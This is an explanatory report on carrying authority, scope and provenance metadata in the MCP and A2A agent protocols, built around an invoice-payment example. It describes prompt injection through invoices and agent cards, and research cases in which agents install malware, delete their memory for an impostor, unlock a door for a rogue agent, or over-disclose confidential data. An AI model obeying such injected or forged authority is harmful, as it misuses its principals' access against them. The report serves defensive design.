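# Should Inter-Agent Communication Protocols Carry Authority and Permission Metadata?

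## What is authority metadata, and where can a message carry it?

Authority metadata is information sent with a request about who delegated it, what it may do and where its contents came from. Whether to send it is a question for any software that acts for somebody else, but it has become urgent because companies now let AI agents read mail, change records and make payments. An agent is a program driven by a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools or other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online identity, contrasts agents with older software, where a person who clicks a button gives a clear instruction that an auditor can find later. When someone forwards an agent a long email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment, the agent has to work out what the instruction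 was and how much authority came with it.

Agents reach tools and each other through shared protocols, and two matter most here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as a way for developers to write to one standard instead of maintaining a separate connector for each data source. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an MCP server offers tools, which are functions such as a database query or a weather lookup, each with a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. The language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The client software around the model then sends a tool call, a short message with the tool's name and the chosen inputs. The project's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion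 a month.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the exchange. The client agent sends a message made of text, files or structured data. The remote agent usually opens a task, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed", and returns a result. The client does not see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A single job often uses both A2A and MCP, since an agent that receives work over A2A may call MCP servers to do it.

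### Ana's invoice

Suppose that Ana asks her assistant, an agent, to pay one invoice from a supplier, Harbour Print, for at most 500 euros, by Friday. The assistant has no way to move money, so it passes the job over A2A to a finance agent that another company runs. The finance agent calls a payment tool over MCP. The request has made three hops, a hop being one handover from one party to the next. Ana is the principal, the person whose authority the agents exercise. The heart of the last message might look like this:

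```json
{
  "name": "make_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Harbour Print",
    "account": "account number from the invoice",
    "amount_eur": 480,
    "reference": "Invoice 2071"
  }
}
```

That is enough to make the payment. Ana appears nowhere in it, and neither do the ceiling of 500 euros and the Friday deadline. Whoever runs the payment tool also cannot tell whether the account number came from Ana's own records or from a PDF that arrived by email. (The complete request carries a few more fields and often a credential, but the finance agent's credential may show only that the finance agent is a customer.)

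### Three kinds of metadata

Before paying, the operator of the payment tool would want to establish that the order began with Ana and that she may spend from this account. The operator would also want to confirm that she gave the job to her assistant, which gave it to this finance agent. The order should cover one invoice from one supplier, up to a certain sum and until a certain day, and the amount and account number should come from a trustworthy source. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives a similar list for tool calls in general. It argues that the system should decide on each call as it happens, instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start.

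These items fall into three kinds:

- **Delegated authority** is the record of who passed power to whom, from Ana to the finance agent. The whole record is the delegation chain.
- **Scope limits** are the bounds on that power: one invoice, Harbour Print, 500 euros, Friday.
- **Provenance** is the record of where a piece of content came from and what has influenced it. Here that means above all the account number.

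Surapani and colleagues mainly distinguish authority from provenance. They describe one graph of who holds authority and who passed it on, and another of where content came from and where it can flow. They want both consulted at the time of the call. Limits belong to the first graph but deserve their own heading because recording them is a different kind of problem. Names and keys are largely enough to record that Ana delegated a payment, but recording the limit "one invoice from Harbour Print" takes a vocabulary that Ana, two agents and a payment company all interpret the same way.

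Provenance needs to be recorded separately from the other metadata, as an example of fraud shows. An attacker sends Ana a copy of Harbour Print's invoice with a different account number on it. Ana ordered the payment, the chain from her to the finance agent is in order, and 480 euros is under the ceiling, but the money goes to the attacker. A note that the account number came from an emailed PDF, and that nobody had compared it with the supplier's earlier invoices, would at least have given the operator a reason to stop. Provenance alone isn't enough either, because tracing an account number to its source doesn't show that Ana wanted anything paid.

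The attacker could also add a sentence to the PDF telling any agent that reads it that the ceiling has gone up and that it should pay 5,000. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. It is dangerous here because the finance agent pays bills for many customers and therefore has wide access to the payment tool. When someone gets a program to use its legitimate power for them, and they lack that power themselves, security engineers call the program a confused deputy, a term older than prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of this problem, in which untrusted content causes an agent to misuse the user's authority.

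### The security terms

Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorization determines whether the sender is allowed to do what it requests. The payment tool's operator can be certain that the finance agent sent the request without knowing whether Ana's order covers it, so a protocol that handles authentication well may still leave authorization unresolved.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two ways for the finance agent to act for Ana. Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies Ana, and as far as the receiver can tell, Ana herself is paying. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiver can see that the finance agent is acting for Ana. An impersonation credential can be made to expire quickly or work only once, but if something goes wrong, the payment log will contain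 only Ana's name and won't show that the agent made the payment. South reports that agents today often act indistinguishably from their users, and recommends delegation instead.

OAuth is the usual web standard for giving someone limited access without giving them a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photographs from the site that stores them. She logs in at an authorization server trusted by the photo site and approves the printing service's access. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a credential to present with each request. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes such a token as the owner's authority on loan, which fits because the printing service gains no power of its own.

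A token usually carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. OAuth leaves it to authorization servers or extensions to the standard to define scope names, according to *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version. The draft also distinguishes bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief, from sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a holder who can also prove possession of a particular key.

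Public-key signatures and keyed hashes both let a receiver detect a forged or altered credential. To sign a message, the issuer uses a private key to compute a value from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A keyed hash is a short value computed from the message and a secret key. It is faster than a signature, but anyone who can check it has the same secret key and could have created it.

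### Three places to put it

Each kind of metadata could sit in text that the model reads, in a structured but unsigned field of the message, or in a signed credential that ordinary code checks. For Ana's payment the possibilities look roughly like this (the field names are invented):

| | Text for the model | Unsigned field | Signed credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | "Ana asked me to have this paid." | `on_behalf_of: ana` | A token that names Ana and the finance agent |
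| Scope limits | "No more than 500 euros, by Friday." | `max_eur: 500` | The ceiling and the date, inside the signed part of a token |
| Provenance | "The account number is from the supplier's PDF." | `account_source: invoice.pdf` | A statement about the account number, signed by whoever recorded its source |

**Text** is easy to forge. The supplier, the sender of an email, the writer of a web page, or anyone else whose words reach the model can write "Ana has approved 5,000 euros", and the model has only wording and context to tell whether the sentence is genuine. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills and address, and client software may put that card into its own model's input. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare describes an attack in which the card's descriptions and example prompts contain injected instructions. But text has an advantage over fields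 and tokens in that Ana can use it to set conditions their designers did not foresee, such as "ask me first if they have added a late fee".

**An unsigned field** is harder for an attacker to reach. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, for instance, provides a metadata object in requests, described for task cancellation as a flexible map of keys and values. If the model fills such a field, a sentence in a PDF can still end up there as `max_eur: 5000`. If ordinary code fills it, a forger has to be one of the parties that write or relay the message, or break into one, but can then write anything in the field. Network encryption protects only one hop at a time. It stops outsiders from altering the assistant's message in transit, but it doesn't stop a dishonest finance agent from reading that message and writing a different one. The payment company receives a well-formed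 number either way. An unsigned field may be good enough inside a single firm, where the same team's code fills it at every hop, but Ana's request goes to another company, one she may never have heard of.

Identifiers can also be mistaken for proof of authority because they look official. An MCP server that keeps a shopping basket between calls may return a handle, a string such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model sends back when it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol maintainers warn that for servers with authentication "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. If a server has no authentication, the handle in effect becomes a bearer token, and the maintainers advise making it hard to guess and short-lived.

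**A signed credential** prevents simple forgeries. If the finance agent changes 500 to 5,000 in a token that the authorization server signed, the signature no longer matches and the payment tool's code refuses the call. Hardt and colleagues require authorization servers to ensure that unauthorized parties cannot generate, alter or guess a valid token, but they don't specify how. A server may sign the token's contents, or it may issue a long random string that the receiver looks up, so that the token itself contains nothing useful to alter.

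An attacker can still do a lot without strictly forging anything. A thief can use a stolen bearer token. Somebody can present a genuine token twice to have the invoice paid twice, unless the operator counts its uses. An attacker can lead the legitimate holder to spend the token within its limits on the wrong thing, as with the altered account number. A signer can also sign something false. Ghumare notes that a valid signature on an agent card shows that nobody has tampered with the card, but the client must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

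All of this assumes an enforcement point, which is ordinary code outside the language model that allows or refuses the action. If a developer instead pastes a signed token into the model's prompt and asks whether it looks valid, the token offers no more protection than any other text. Doing this can also leak the token, since, as Ghumare notes, every agent in a chain can read the credentials that pass through it in messages.

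### Two questions in one

Whether inter-agent protocols should carry authority metadata depends first on whether the information should travel with the request at all. It doesn't have to, since the payment company could hold standing instructions from Ana, or message her and wait for her to confirm. Sending the information with the request lets the operator decide immediately, even if it has never dealt with Ana before, but it also reveals something about her affairs to every company on the route.

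The other question is whether MCP and A2A are the right place to define it. A protocol can use information that it doesn't define or carry in its own messages. MCP, for example, uses OAuth tokens, which were defined elsewhere and normally travel in a header of the web request. Defining the metadata in the protocol would help two companies with no prior dealings interpret `max_eur` the same way, but it would also tie a very large number of different tools to one vocabulary. Someone may well want Ana's 500-euro limit to reach the payment tool signed and intact, and still think the MCP specification is the wrong place to define it.

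## What do MCP and A2A carry today?

MCP and A2A both have rules for deciding whether a caller may make a request. MCP's current rules are in the specification dated 28 July 2026, and A2A's are in version 1.0, released in March 2026. These rules work reasonably well between systems that communicate directly, such as the finance agent and the payment tool. They give the payment tool much less information about Ana, who is two hops behind the finance agent.

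### An authorized MCP call

Suppose the finance agent has never used this payment tool before. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* lays out what happens when it tries:

1. The agent's client software sends the `make_payment` call with no token. The payment company's MCP server refuses it with the web status code 401, "Unauthorized", and gives the address of a small file about itself. It should also name the scope that the call needs, say `payments:write`.
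2. The client fetches the file, which names the authorization server that issues tokens for this tool, and then fetches that server's own description. This step is called discovery.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. It may have registered beforehand, or it may use a web address as its identifier, where the authorization server can look up its details.
4. The client opens a browser page at the authorization server, and a user logs in and approves the access. The request for approval includes the address of the MCP server where the client means to use the token. It also includes a value computed from a secret that the client has just generated.
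5. The browser returns to the client with a code. The client exchanges the code, together with the secret, for an access token. Somebody who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
6. The client repeats the call with the token in a header of the web request, as it must for every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server in particular.

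A token may turn out to be too narrow. If the finance agent's token covers only `invoices:read`, the server should answer the payment call with a scope challenge, roughly like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments:write"
```

The client then adds the missing scope to all the scopes it has requested before, asks for approval of the whole set, and retries the call. The specification calls this step-up authorization. Keeping the old scopes prevents the client from losing a permission it needs for other work, but the agent's power over the tool tends to grow during a job, even if each step needs only a little of it.

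The server may determine the required scope from the arguments of each call, so a payment company could require a special scope for payments above 500 euros. But the company would have to invent the scope's name and meaning itself, and the finance agent would have no standard way to discover that the 500-euro threshold was related to Ana's limit.

Step 4 assumes that the right person is at the browser. That is true when Ana's own assistant connects to her calendar, but less likely here, because Ana is talking to her assistant, not to the finance agent. An employee of the finance company might approve the access once for all its customers, or the agent might log in on its own behalf with no person involved, which OAuth also allows. Either way, the token is valid even though Ana had no part in approving it. An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets an employer's login system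 decide on access instead of the person at the browser.

The July 2026 revision of MCP still adds no record of the parties further back in the chain. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) lists six refinements, none of them a fundamentally new authorization concept. One blocks an attack in which a dishonest authorization server gets a client to hand over an authorization code that an honest server issued. If the reply names an issuer, the client must now compare it with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. Other refinements concern discovery, the reuse of client credentials and the handling of long jobs. All six make it clearer which client, server and authorization server belong together.

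All of this is optional, so a developer can publish an MCP server with no authorization and still comply with the specification. For servers that clients reach over the web, most of the checks become mandatory if the developer does support authorization. Many other MCP servers run on the user's computer and exchange messages with the client over STDIO, the standard input and output channels for passing text between programs. Under the specification, these servers should not follow the authorization flow and should instead take their credentials "from the environment", which often means a secret key in the computer's settings. Such a key typically gives the program the same access for every request, regardless of whose document prompted it.

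### Why a server must refuse other servers' tokens

An MCP server "**MUST NOT** accept or transit any other tokens" than those meant for its own resources. The ban on accepting other tokens and the ban on passing them on protect against different things.

Suppose Ana's assistant also uses a weather server that relies on the same authorization server as the payment server. If the payment server accepted any genuine token from that authorization server, the weather server's operator could take the token the assistant sent and try to make a payment with it. Binding each token to one recipient, called its audience, prevents this. Dissanayaka traces the stricter rules of 2026 to earlier failures of this type and to confused-deputy failures.

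Binding a token to one MCP server depends partly on the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the intended MCP server in every token request, but some authorization servers do not support such requests. An MCP server that receives a token without an audience must verify in another way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

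The ban on passing tokens along protects downstream services. If the payment server forwards the finance agent's token to a bank, the bank can't tell whether the payment company or the finance agent is calling, and a leak at either company exposes both services. Glama's *Security Best Practices*, a copy of MCP's own guidance from June 2025, similarly says that forwarding can get around rate limits and traffic monitoring that depend on the token's audience, and that it spoils the audit trail.

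The rule is sound, but the payment company still needs a way to instruct the bank. Under the MCP specification, the company's server may act as an OAuth client of the bank and use "a separate token" issued by the bank's authorization server. The specification doesn't define how the new token should relate to the old one. The payment company might use a standing credential of its own, in which case the bank sees only the payment company. It could also send Ana through another consent page, or use OAuth token exchange to obtain a token that still identifies her. All three options comply with MCP, but they give the bank very different information.

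In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, the blogger peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 version forbade passthrough but offered no standard way to authenticate to the next service, and argued that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The 2026 text is explicit about the separate token, which helps, but a developer still has to decide how to get one and what information it should carry about the original user.

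MCP does regulate one dangerous case at the next hop. Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service and use a single fixed client ID with it. If that service has a record of Ana approving the proxy, it may skip the consent page the next time. An attacker who registers a new client with the proxy could then try to use her earlier approval to obtain access. The proxy must therefore get Ana's consent separately for each newly registered client before sending her to the other service. This rule controls who may start the flow, but doesn't limit what the resulting token can be used for.

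### What A2A checks

A2A also leaves login to ordinary web security. The finance agent's card lists the kinds of credential it accepts, and Ana's assistant obtains one separately and sends it in each web request. A2A Protocol requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request according to what its card declares. Besides OAuth tokens, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data fields, provides for an API key, a fixed secret string that may travel in a header, in a cookie or in the query part of a web address. MCP forbids putting access tokens in the query part, since web addresses easily end up in logs.

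**Signed agent cards.** The finance company can choose to sign its card. Its software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and removes unnecessary spaces, so that everyone computes the signature over the same bytes. It then signs the result and attaches the signature with an identifier for the key. The assistant's software should verify at least one signature before trusting the card.

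The signature may come with a web address for the public key, but an impostor could sign a fake card and link to their own key, and the signature would still verify. The assistant's operator therefore needs some other basis for trusting the address, such as a list of known companies. The card describes the finance agent to the assistant but gives the finance agent no information about Ana or her assistant, and the signature doesn't cover the messages that follow.

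**Skills and their scopes.** A card can also state which scopes each skill needs. The finance agent might offer `read-statement` and `pay-invoice`, and require a stronger permission for `pay-invoice`. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out in its post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* that an A2A message has no field for naming the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the content.

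The released A2A specification lets an agent base its authorization decision on the "specific skills requested", but if the request is a paragraph and a PDF, a language model may have to decide which skill that is. The instruction hidden in the invoice could then influence which permission is checked. A careful developer would check again in ordinary code just before the finance agent calls the payment tool, when the action has a definite name. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation up front.

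**Access to tasks.** Once the finance agent has opened a task for Ana's invoice, it must check the caller's permission on every request to read, cancel or follow that task. A caller who has only the task's identifier should be refused without learning whether the task exists. A2A leaves the access model to each agent, which might divide tasks by user, project or company.

These checks can only be as specific as the identity in the credential. If the assistant's operator uses one API key for all its customers, the finance agent can block other companies from Ana's task but can't reliably block the operator's other customers. Support for more specific checks is fairly recent in some software. *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026), from the Java server project WildFly, describes per-user task authorization as the headline feature of version 1.1.0 of A2A's Java toolkit.

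MCP also has long-running tasks, but A2A's specification is stricter about them. The security company Mindgard found that an MCP proposal had required servers to check, on each task-related request, that the client may access the task, but that the sentence requiring this is missing from the specification published in July 2026. MCP's general token rules still apply where a server uses authorization, but they establish only that the caller may use the server, not that the task belongs to the caller.

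### Stopping to ask for permission

An A2A agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause the task and set its state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, a feature with no close parallel in MCP. The agent might need an OAuth token for another service, or a person's approval before it deletes something.

Suppose the finance agent pauses because it has no permission to pay from Ana's account. It must include a message explaining what it needs, unless the two sides have already arranged another way to handle this. The assistant can refuse, ask for changes, get the approval itself or pass the question to Ana. If the assistant were working for another agent, it could pause its own task too, and so on up the chain until the request reached somebody able to decide. The finance agent should keep accepting messages about the task while it is paused, so that Ana can correct the request instead of just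 agreeing to it.

The specification recommends sending the credential that grants permission directly to the agent that asked for it, over a secure channel rather than in the messages. If the parties send it through the chain instead, they should bind it to the requesting agent and encrypt any sensitive contents. The finance agent may resume work as soon as it has the credential, without waiting for another message from the assistant.

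This is a good way to get a question to Ana, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the question she sees includes the details that matter. Each agent that pauses its task writes its own explanation, usually as free text. "Approve a payment of 480 euros to Harbour Print" may reach her as "Approve the invoice", with no mention of the new account number.

A2A also does not specify whether her yes covers only this payment or any payment until Friday, or whether she can take it back. AGNTCY quotes the working draft as stating that A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the resulting decision or credential. The draft adds that the pause alone authorizes nothing, and that an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task. These rules must come from the agent's developers, the credential's issuer or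 an extension.

Ghumare presents these limits as part of the specification, but release 1.0.0 doesn't contain that section. The release's rules on pausing end with the advice about secure channels. Neither version defines what an approval covers. The draft expressly forbids developers to treat the pause as permission or to apply one approval to later messages, while under the release developers must infer these limits from the general duty to authorize requests.

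### Metadata that the receiver may ignore

A developer who wants to send Ana's limit along in a structured form can put it in A2A's metadata map, and an extension can give the values there an agreed meaning. The finance agent would list the extension on its card under a web address that serves as its name, the assistant would activate it in a header, and the limit would sit in the metadata under that same name:

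```json
"metadata": {
  "https://example.com/spending-limit/v1": {
    "max_eur": 500,
    "expires": "Friday"
  }
}
```

This spending-limit extension is invented, but the extension mechanism is part of release 1.0.0. If the finance agent doesn't support the extension, it should ignore it and carry on with the task, which makes the mechanism awkward for limits. The agent that receives a request can mark an extension as mandatory on its card, and must then reject callers that don't support it, but a caller can't make an extension mandatory for the receiver. Ana's assistant can read the card first and refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't list the extension, but it can't rely on the protocol to stop an agent that doesn't understand a limit attached to a message.

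Ignoring the unknown part is sensible when it is a citation style or a map location, but when it is a spending limit, the payment goes ahead without the limit.

Extensions for authority are at an early stage. The A2A Project set up its *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) in May. The extension concerns the approval step and is experimental, with a warning that its format may change. AGNTCY also quotes the project's instruction to developers, in its guide to extensions, to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. A field such as `max_eur: 5000` must never raise a limit that the finance agent would otherwise apply.

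### Ana's payment, hop by hop

Ana logs in to the assistant's own app and gives her instruction there, so the assistant's operator knows who she is and has her exact words. Neither MCP nor A2A covers this step.

The assistant then writes to the finance agent over A2A, asks it to pay invoice 2071 from Harbour Print, and attaches the PDF. It includes the ceiling and the deadline in the text. The assistant's credential identifies its operator. The finance agent has only the assistant's word that Ana asked for this.

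When the finance agent calls the payment tool, it can't forward the assistant's credential, because MCP clients may send only tokens that the tool's authorization server has issued. The agent uses its own token and fills in the payee, the account number, the amount and the reference, so the request doesn't include Ana's name or her limits.

The table shows what is left after each hop without any extension or special arrangement. The last column covers the payment's next hop, to the bank.

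| Information | Assistant to finance agent (A2A) | Finance agent to payment tool (MCP) | Payment tool to bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | Credential for the assistant's operator | Token for the finance agent | Separate credential, usually for the payment company |
| That Ana gave the order | Text only | Gone | Gone |
| That her assistant passed it on | Shown by the credential | Gone | Gone |
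| One invoice from Harbour Print | Text and the attached PDF | Payee and reference, as the finance agent entered them | Whatever the payment company enters |
| At most 500 euros, by Friday | Text only | Gone; only the chosen amount remains | Gone; only the chosen amount remains |
| Source of the account number | The PDF, if the assistant attaches it | Gone | Gone |

The released features allow a better approach if all the companies implement them. The finance agent could pause the task and have the assistant show Ana a link to the payment company's consent page. She would log in there and approve access for the finance agent, which would then receive a token directly. This would give the payment company's authorization server first-hand evidence of Ana's approval that the finance agent couldn't fabricate.

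Even then, Ana has probably approved something like `payments:write`. Unless the payment company has built a narrower permission, the token would let the finance agent pay other people from her account until the token expires, and it would not show that the assistant was involved. Ana has also had to log in at the payment company in the middle of an errand she delegated so that she wouldn't have to deal with it. That may be acceptable for one large payment, but a job that uses a dozen tools could bring a dozen login requests.

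### How many servers use authorization?

MCP authorization is optional, so its effect depends on how many servers turn it on. The usual baseline comes from the security company Knostic, which found nearly 2,000 MCP servers on the internet in 2025. Its researchers checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them showed their list of tools to a caller without credentials.

This result covers only servers that an internet scan can reach, which excludes local STDIO servers and servers inside company networks, where a business would be more likely to keep its payment tools. The scan also counts a public documentation search, which may need no login, the same way as a server that holds customer records. Listing tools without authentication is a smaller lapse than running them without it, because a server can let anyone read the list and still require a token for each call. The scan took place about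 a year before the July 2026 revision, so it can't serve as an estimate for the servers now in use.

Developers have also had little time to adopt A2A's newer rules. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript toolkit reached general availability for version 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final, and that toolkits include a compatibility mode for version 0.3. An up-to-date agent at one company can therefore be talking to an older one at another.

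An outside scan could show that every server requires a token, but it would still leave most of Ana's problem unmeasured. Only the companies that issue and check the tokens can see whether the ones a server accepts name a customer or only the calling agent.

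## Do agents obey false claims of authority, and do checks in code stop the harm?

A finance agent that uses one broad permission for all its customers has a problem that programmers ran into about fifty years ago.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records.

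One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The customer had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right for another purpose, but its request to open the file didn't show which purpose it was for. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. Its output code was correct when written, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler can't simply refuse to write to other directories, because customers sometimes have good reason to send output there. A list of forbidden names would need a new entry whenever someone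 added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, which both identifies a file and gives the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

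The finance agent is in much the same position as the compiler, with an account number in place of the file name. But an agent is harder to fix. The compiler used separate code for statistics and debugging output, so its programmers at least knew which authority each piece should use. A language model receives Ana's order, her assistant's message and the supplier's invoice as one stretch of text, and may follow instructions in the wrong part. Text in an invoice can also change which action the agent takes, whereas Hardy's customer could change only which file the compiler wrote to.

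### Claims of authority that agents accepted

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents with access to a command terminal could be made to install malicious software. They ran the agents on 18 language models that were current in July 2025. The instruction came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from a second agent that had read such a document and passed the request on. Seventeen models (94.4%) carried out the instruction when it came from the user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from the document, and all 18 when it came from the other agent. Llama 4 installed the software only when the other agent asked.

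The 100% in the last result sounds worse than it is, because it means only that every model obeyed at least once. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it obeyed once. They also kept the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) short to see what the models would do without detailed security advice.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the first agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but the agent may just have been doing its assigned job, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Real deployments have the same ambiguity. The finance agent exists to carry out requests from other companies' agents, so a message from one of them looks like normal work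 whether or not a customer is behind it.

A false claim of authority can also be as simple as a display name. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to Chris, the name of the agent Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account's user ID was not the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the name. On request, it deleted its memory and settings files and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

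A Discord user's ID stays the same across channels, so a few lines of ordinary code could have compared it with the owner's both times. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still make the comparison.

Some attempts to claim false authority failed. When another researcher sent more than 14 variations of invented administrator tags, the agent answered that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Several people also tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone succeeded. These individual cases from one laboratory show that an agent can obey a false claim of authority, but not how often this happens.

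The closest modern parallel to Hardy's story is an attack that Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. In a household system where every agent receives every message, the user installs a web search agent from an outside developer, who has hidden an instruction in it. Whenever the user searches for something, the search agent also asks the other agents to unlock the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, and it opens the door. Ji and colleagues got the same result using a search agent without the hidden instruction, by planting the instruction in content it retrieved. They also reproduced the attack on other multi-agent systems, including one where agents message each other individually.

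Their defence, SEAgent, records which agents and tools have passed information to each other, and uses ordinary code to apply fixed rules to that record. One rule forbids unverified agents from causing any action above low sensitivity, directly or through other agents. The path to the lock begins with an unverified agent, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the smart-lock agent has already decided to make it.

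Ji and colleagues demonstrate this protection only on the door scenario because they found no large benchmark for attacks between agents. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks that hide instructions in tool results, SEAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 39% to zero. Both results depend on correct labels for agents and tools. In the benchmarks, a language model proposed the labels and people checked them. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, including harmful ones.

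Designers can also set an agent's trust in other agents too high. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 1,488 conversations in which one agent asked for help from a second agent that held confidential information. They set the second agent's trust in the first at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. With the DeepSeek model, the average rate at which the second agent disclosed more than the task required rose from 12% at the lowest setting to 50% at the highest. With Llama 3 8B, a small model, it rose from 5% to 71%. The agents also completed more tasks at higher trust, which gives designers a reason to raise the setting.

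Part of the rise follows from the experiment's design, because the trust setting itself adjusted how strictly the agent refused and how much detail it gave. The design does not explain the effect of supervision, however. When Xu and colleagues added a guardian agent to oversee the exchange, the share of high-trust conversations in which Llama disclosed too much fell sharply, but only to 36%.

### Can training teach a model whom to obey?

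Developers have tried to solve the problem inside the model by training it to rank its sources by authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes the ranking in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The ranking has levels for root, system, developer and user instructions, and it gives a tool's output no authority by default. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models describes a related ranking that isn't strict. If models followed such rankings reliably, a false claim in an invoice would do no harm, because an invoice reaches the model as data.

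Another company's agent is not quite a user or a tool, but the software around the finance agent has to present the assistant's message to the model at some level of authority. If the software treats the message as a user's instruction, a compromised assistant gets a user's authority. If it treats the message as tool output, the finance agent should in principle ignore the order to pay.

Ranking the sources also doesn't settle which words are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an agent reads for its user. If the user has asked for a summary, the email is content to report, but in another context the same email amounts to an instruction to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. Similarly, the finance agent has to take the amount from Ana's invoice but must not take a new spending ceiling from it.

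McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, measured how well models keep to the ranking in *IH-Benchmark*. They ran 2,688 scenarios, most with a conflict between two sources, on 32 model configurations. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request against text in a tool's output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so training can evidently make a large difference. Several models also resisted unauthorized tool actions better than they resisted injected text that changed the language or facts of an answer. For payments, resisting unauthorized actions matters more, but an attacker who can send a thousand invoices can still succeed when most attempts fail.

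A protocol that passed authority along as text would require finer distinctions, since Ana, her assistant, the finance company and the supplier all have different standing. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged instructions with up to 12 numbered privilege levels and told the model that lower numbers take priority. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the thirteen models tested, completing 42.7% of 853 tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 managed 39.4%. The tests involved no attacks, and many of the conflicting instructions concerned matters such as how to indent code.

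However, Zhang and colleagues failed a whole task for a single mistake, and a typical coding task required the model to follow six winning style rules and write a program that passed tests. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the model chose the wrong instruction 60% of the time. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with high effort, and newer models may do better still.

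The models' sensitivity to notation is more worrying for a protocol designer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores that expressed the same order, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 percentage points on the coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8 points. They also assumed that trusted software had written every tag, and did not test forged tags, such as an attacker writing "Privilege 1" in an invoice.

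The position of an instruction can affect whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families, keeping the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changing only their delivery. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. That share fell to between 23% and 63% when the instructions were in separate messages.

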